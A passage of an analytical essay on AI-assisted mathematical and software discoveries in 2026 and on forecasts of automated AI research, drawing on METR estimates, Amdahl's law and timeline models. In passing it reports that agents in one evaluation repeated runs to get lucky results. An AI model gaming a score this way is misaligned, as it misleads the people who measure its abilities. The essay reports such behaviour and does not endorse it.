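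*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a version of the argument in ordinary mathematical prose runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge did not publish that version, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At ten pages an hour, reading it would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. That may well be longer than Alpöge and Claude took to find the argument, whereas discovering a result usually takes longer than learning it.

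Nobody is likely to learn the proof that way. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak. If the main ideas fit into a few lectures, they will quickly become easier to learn. If the argument needs most of those pages, mathematicians may know for a long time that the hypothesis is true without being able to explain why.

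### Retrieval mistaken for discovery

A model that finds an old solution in the literature can appear to have discovered it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted his post.

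Finding the papers was still useful, since Bloom knows the field well and had missed them. But GPT-5 only had to recognise a solution, which is much easier than producing one.

Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, is a less clear-cut case. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. This DNA builds a virus-like shell but no tail, and it needs a tail to enter a cell. The team's unpublished answer was that the DNA can take tails from viruses that infect other species. In early 2025 they gave the co-scientist the question, and within two days its top hypothesis matched their answer.

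This was rediscovery with a large hint, because the co-scientist had access to the team's 2023 paper showing that the DNA takes tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from a wider range of viruses, but comparing its two days with the team's ten years gives it credit for work that the team had already done and published. The wording of the question may also have been a hint.

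Developers now take more care to confirm that a result is new. In August, Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found its bound on the zeros. The risk of mistaking a known result for a new one is also small for the most famous problems, because hundreds of specialists would have noticed a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. It is greater for obscure problems, where perhaps a handful of people have read the relevant papers.

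### Has the rate of discovery risen?

Individual announcements don't show whether the world is discovering more than before. *How much has discovery accelerated?* uses public records to check whether the number of discoveries has grown faster since January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the survey warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest rise is in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The last column below applies the rate so far in 2026 to the rest of the year.

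| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI's share of this is uncertain. The records credit AI with finding at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL but only about 1% of Microsoft's, perhaps because many people who use AI don't mention it. The new flaws may also matter less on average than earlier ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by 10%. However, attackers sometimes start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

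The survey finds that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but that the acceleration is hard to measure. New preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 a month to 743, but not every paper contains a discovery. By August, AI had helped to solve only three problems from five well-known lists of open problems. Solutions to problems on Erdős's much longer list have increased, but their dates are unreliable, and part of the increase came in 2024, for reasons nobody has explained.

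The evidence that AI can discover results outside tests is much stronger now. Of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, mathematicians had solved one by August 2026. AI has since helped to solve two more, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution in September, and Fortnow mentions on Computational Complexity that the solution has a formal proof.

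The survey found no clear acceleration in optimisation (making programs faster or more efficient). It covered seven series of records, including the NanoGPT and CIFAR speedruns. In the chess program Stockfish, one of many changes was credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. The lack of a clear acceleration was surprising because in January a group of researchers had reported using a simple model to improve on the best known results in all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost.

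One of the seven series, the matrix multiplication exponent, fell sharply soon afterwards. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010, all by people, lowered it by a total of about 0.0024, to 2.3713. OpenAI's October release then lowered it to 2.25 in one step, a drop about 50 times as large. The exponent is a theoretical limit for extremely large tables, so the new result may never make a real program faster, but it shows how quickly a flat trend can become out of date.

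### Why some fields have accelerated more than others

The first of the survey's four possible explanations is that people have spent heavily on searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing them. But spending can't be the whole explanation. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people had also used a great many tokens on the NanoGPT speedrun and achieved little.

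The second possibility is that some problems suit language models better. Quick verification is probably part of the reason, although the survey mentions it only in a note. If a program can test an answer in seconds, a model can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. Programs can test whether an attack on software works, and Lean can check proofs. But a program can also measure the result of a speedrun, so quick verification alone can't explain why optimisation has lagged.

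Part of the difference may come from how the results are counted. Every new flaw adds one to the total, however minor, and large programs seem to contain many flaws. A speedrun record changes only when somebody beats it, which becomes harder each time. If AI made both kinds of search equally productive, we would still expect the count of flaws to rise more sharply.

The third explanation is secrecy. AI companies have reasons to keep improvements in their training methods secret, and they announce only some of these improvements. OpenAI, for example, says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its text generation over 15% more efficient, a gain that would not appear in any of the public series. Secrecy could explain why no acceleration is visible in AI training, but it could hardly explain why none is visible in Stockfish, whose developers work in public.

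Finally, some of the data are too sparse to show a change. The maker of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, publishes one speed comparison a year, and the record for the Hutter Prize, a data compression contest, has stood since October 2023.

None of the series covers laboratory science. Biologists and chemists rarely have a single number that measures their progress, and their experiments take much longer to check than a proof in Lean. If fast verification matters as much as it seems to, progress in these fields should be slower, but these records contain no data to test that.

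### The missing count of failed attempts

Announcements of AI discoveries usually leave out the problems the model failed to solve, just as histories of science leave out the people who failed. OpenAI's October release is an exception. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, or 9.3%.

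Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release a few days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 (about 234, or 6% of the problems) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

They also estimate, very roughly, that each published result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about as much, dividing by the success rate of 0.06 gives an expected cost of roughly $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. GPT-6 Astra's run on the 68 Erdős problems falls within this range, at about $20,000 for two solutions, or $10,000 each. Both are very small sums for results that mathematicians had failed to find, but the first estimate is too low if models work longer on problems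 they can't solve, as they may well do.

The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of problems. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, nearly five times as high. It published prompts or a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders can't tell how close the failures came or what the solved problems had in common.

Anthropic's account of the August result is more informative about a single problem. It includes the 650 ideas that failed and the 30 helpers that found nothing new, which is more than historians know about most human discoveries. But it omits how many other famous problems Claude failed to solve when Anthropic's staff asked it to try. Also, no one has counted the hours that mathematicians spent on OpenAI's 4,000 problems, so we can't compare how much effort the two kinds of search took.

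## What the gap means for forecasts of automated discovery

Until 2026, forecasters had almost no AI discoveries to count, so they often relied on one of two inferences. Some took high scores on questions with known answers as a sign that models could do research. Others noticed that models had discovered almost nothing and concluded that discoveries were a long way off.

High scores have been a poor guide to what a model can do in research at the time. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier but solved hardly any of the open Erdős problems, and experts rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations. The scores were more useful as an early warning, since they rose for most of a year before the famous proofs appeared. But to use them this way in biology or AI research, a forecaster needs to know how long discoveries will lag behind scores, and mathematics provides only one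 example of that delay.

### Why models that knew so much had discovered nothing

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) recalls asking Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about two years earlier why language models, given their vast knowledge of many fields, couldn't connect ideas from them and make new discoveries.

It was a good question, and a natural answer was that models lacked something discovery needs. In mathematics, that answer held up for about two years. Patel now describes models as searching for connections in just this way and producing hundreds of important results.

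The lack of discoveries was weak evidence because success at a long task can rise suddenly. Suppose a proof needs ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time finishes about one proof in 1,000. At 80% per step it finishes about one in nine, and at 90% about one in three. Someone who counted only finished proofs would see almost no progress for years, even if the model was improving steadily.

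Nobody had published a large count of failed attempts either. A model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but at that rate it would produce about 40 new results from the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI later gave its model. A lack of discoveries is more informative when people have made many serious attempts with current models and recorded the failures.

Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that models are already good at, because it rewards persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring areas.

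The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without that ability. He also argues that this ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject and so may value a new concept more than a proof, while AI companies mainly want methods that work.

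One of Patel's examples is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because many people had already seen the promise of its main mechanism, attention. Douglas may be right, but he is judging in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 had to pick attention out from many other promising ideas, so the example is poor evidence of how soon AI will make similar discoveries.

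Another objection, made by a critic named Cindy Wu in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, is that most of the work in AI research lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He adds that better training data explains more of the progress since 2019 than better designs, and that the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

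This answers part of Wu's objection. A score lets an agent test ideas without supervision, and agents did much better in the NanoGPT speedrun than on open-ended questions. But the agents in InnovationEval also had a score, and they repeated runs to get lucky results. Patel also suggests measuring how fast a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Developers can't yet build a strong model even from text up to 1930, so nobody will be able to run that test soon.

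### When AI speeds up only part of research

Forecasts also have to allow for the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up. Anthropic reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement when choosing goals.

A formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much this matters. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

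1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

times faster. Suppose that execution, meaning writing code, running experiments and analysing the data, takes 60% of research time, and AI makes it 20 times faster. Execution then takes 3% of the original time, and everything else still takes 40%. The project takes 43% as long as before, so it goes about 2.3 times faster.

| Execution's share of research time | Execution 5 times faster | 20 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
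|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |

If AI does 60% of a project's work, speeding up that work 100-fold instead of 20-fold hardly shortens the project. Having AI also do half of the remaining work at the original 20-fold speed would help much more, making the whole project about 4.2 times faster. Most known-answer benchmarks supply the problem and the framing, so their scores mainly indicate how fast execution is improving and give little evidence of how much of the remaining work AI can do.

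The formula assumes that people will keep dividing their time in the same way, and they may not. Researchers choose ideas carefully partly because testing a bad one takes a long time. In Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an Anthropic researcher says that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. If a test takes minutes, a researcher can run it instead of spending a week deciding whether to, and the project may speed up by more than the formula allows. But someone then has to make sense of the extra results.

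### What a forecaster would need to measure

To use the formula, a forecaster needs to know how researchers spend their time, especially how much they spend choosing problems and judging results. The forecaster could get this from diaries or work logs, and would also need an AI system's success rate without hints and the time and money needed to check its work.

An example shows how much these last two numbers can change a forecast. Suppose a human researcher succeeds in one out of ten attempts. Each attempt takes a week, so a success takes ten weeks on average. An AI agent makes each attempt 20 times faster. It succeeds 80% of the time if somebody tells it the idea, but only 4% of the time if it has to find the idea itself.

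The human takes ten weeks per success. With the hint, the agent succeeds in 80% of attempts, so it needs an average of 1.25 attempts, or about a sixteenth of a week, per success. That makes it look 160 times as fast as the human. Without the hint, it succeeds in 4% of attempts, so it needs 25 attempts, or 1.25 weeks, and is actually eight times as fast. If a person must also spend one working day checking each attempt, the checking adds five weeks. Each success then takes 6.25 weeks, and the agent is only 1.6 times as fast as the human.

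The same agent could therefore transform a field where a program checks the results and make little difference in one where people must check them. Researchers could measure all of these numbers for a single type of project, but so far they have usually measured one at a time, on different tasks and with different models.

### Time horizons

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is the growth in models' time horizons, measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with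 checkable answers.

METR also tested models on tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend to research therefore assumes that judgement will improve along with execution.

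The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But at the current rate of doubling, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

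However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, the usual assumption that equal multiples are equally hard fits well, so the discrepancy matters more for older parts of the trend than for recent ones.

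METR usually measures a task's length by the average time of the people who succeeded at it. Applied to research, this would leave out the failed attempts, which make up most of the search. In the earlier example, each attempt at a result took two days and had a 1 in 200 chance of success. The successful attempt would count as a two-day task, or about 16 hours, which is within a 27-hour horizon, even though the whole search takes 400 days on average.

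If AI systems had to handle the whole search as a single task 200 times as long, the length of task they can manage would have to double nearly eight more times, which would take about two years and four months at the current rate. If they could instead make hundreds of two-day attempts at once and have a program pick out the success, they might need no further doublings. So how long the gap delays a discovery depends on whether anyone can check attempts quickly and cheaply.

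Data from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary work is also harder than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, these ratios correspond to about a year and a half of progress. Naam finds that the difference is growing, however, so models' performance on real work may be falling further behind their performance on benchmarks.

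Forecasts of the trend have also been hard to judge before the forecast date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her prediction already seemed much too low. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original prediction. The tasks changed between the March and November estimates, so the two are not strictly comparable.

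### The acceleration at Anthropic

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by measuring how fast a whole research organisation makes progress. METR's staff did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

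Their main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may also come from unusually slow progress before late 2025.

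METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

An estimate like this accounts for research judgement better than a benchmark score does. If choosing experiments or interpreting results had delayed Anthropic's researchers, the measured pace would already be slower. But the index consists of tests with known answers, so the estimate shows how fast people and AI together are producing models that score well. It doesn't show that AI can choose what to work on. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although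 some saw signs that it soon might.

Anthropic's staff also said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is compatible with a much smaller overall acceleration. If AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives

f = (1 − 1 ÷ 1.7) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.45.

The two figures agree if AI makes 45% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest. This is only a rough check, since METR considered the polls very loose evidence and staff voted with emoji.

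The calculation also treats staff time as the only limit on progress. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. Researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first. Doubling overall progress should therefore require speeding up the research work by far more than a factor of two. On this view, an apparently modest acceleration in overall progress is a sign that AI is already speeding up the research work a great deal.

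Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### From 2027 to 2050

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed their forecasts within days of METR's report. They think METR's figures imply that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast. The group's model had given this a less than 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

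The group's main milestone is when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

Lifland and colleagues model judgement as "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line puts the milestone in July or September 2027. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date moved to February 2027. In a typical matching run, AI had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

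They inferred this level of taste from the acceleration and did not measure it. Direct tests suggest a lower level, at least for models working alone. In InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations, agents abandoned good ideas too early, and METR's staff found no use for evaluations designed by AI. The agents in those tests had much smaller budgets than a company has, and some were older models, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

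The group's other methods give dates from 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is limited evidence for those dates, because several of the methods use the same METR estimate or extend reports from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent pace was a temporary jump, most of the dates will be too early.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed one new model's unusually high score to extra computing power and organisational investment.

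But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Perhaps this help became much more important within a few weeks. Improvements may also be getting harder to find, and if AI was only making up for this, it could be contributing a lot while overall progress stayed steady.

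Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil says he mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about feedback. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI automates AI research, it will probably keep finding much better ways to use the same computing power, making years of progress in months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. So they could agree about how good AI's research judgement is and still disagree about the date, because better judgement helps less if every idea needs more computing power to test.

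The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among people who assumed this would happen by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of past predictions) said 2047. This milestone requires judgement in every profession, so it should come much later than the automation of AI research unless that automation quickly leads to it. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's famous proofs.

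### A stock of reachable results or a queue of experiments

Some of this disagreement is about how many discoveries can be made from existing knowledge. In an interview with Patel, Terence Tao discussed what the programme calls a "deductive overhang". If a field's papers and data already imply many conclusions that nobody has drawn, AI could find them quickly without new experiments.

Late discoveries such as belief propagation give this idea some support. Claude's bound on the zeta function's zeros and OpenAI's October release support it more strongly, at least in mathematics.

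A burst like this could be short. Suppose 1,000 results in a field are within reach, new data brings another 50 within reach each year, and AI finds 500 a year. The stock of reachable results falls by 450 a year and runs out in a little over two years. After that, AI can find only the 50 new results each year. If every two discoveries also bring one more result within reach, the stock lasts five years and the pace then settles at 100 a year. If each discovery brings at least one more within reach, the stock never runs out. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, so a forecaster shouldn't assume the pace of a first burst will continue.

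In laboratory science, slow experiments may prevent any burst. If 70% of a project consists of waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, AI that does everything else instantly will make the project only about 1.4 times as fast.

AI might still reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them well. In the earlier example of 1,000 points in a row, someone who chose each question well found the threshold in ten questions, while someone who took examples at random needed 1,500 on average. If each question or example were an experiment that took a month, and only one could run at a time, that would be ten months instead of 125 years. But a laboratory that could run all 1,500 experiments at once would finish in a month. Good choices therefore save the most time in fields that can run only a few experiments at once, and they require the kind of judgement that AI agents have so far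 lacked.

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers, but a large training run takes time and uses scarce chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how strong this evidence is.

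Quick verification has limits even in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof in a day but can't show whether a new concept is worth having. Part of Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, covers conceptual breakthroughs that can take a century to verify. An AI system that learns mainly from quick checks would get little practice at proposing such concepts.

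Forecasters could look for evidence in which discoveries come first. If many results are already within reach, AI should have many early major successes in biology and chemistry, drawn from old data and papers that nobody had connected. If experiments limit the pace of discovery, such successes will be rare, and most new results will appear only as fast as laboratories can test them.
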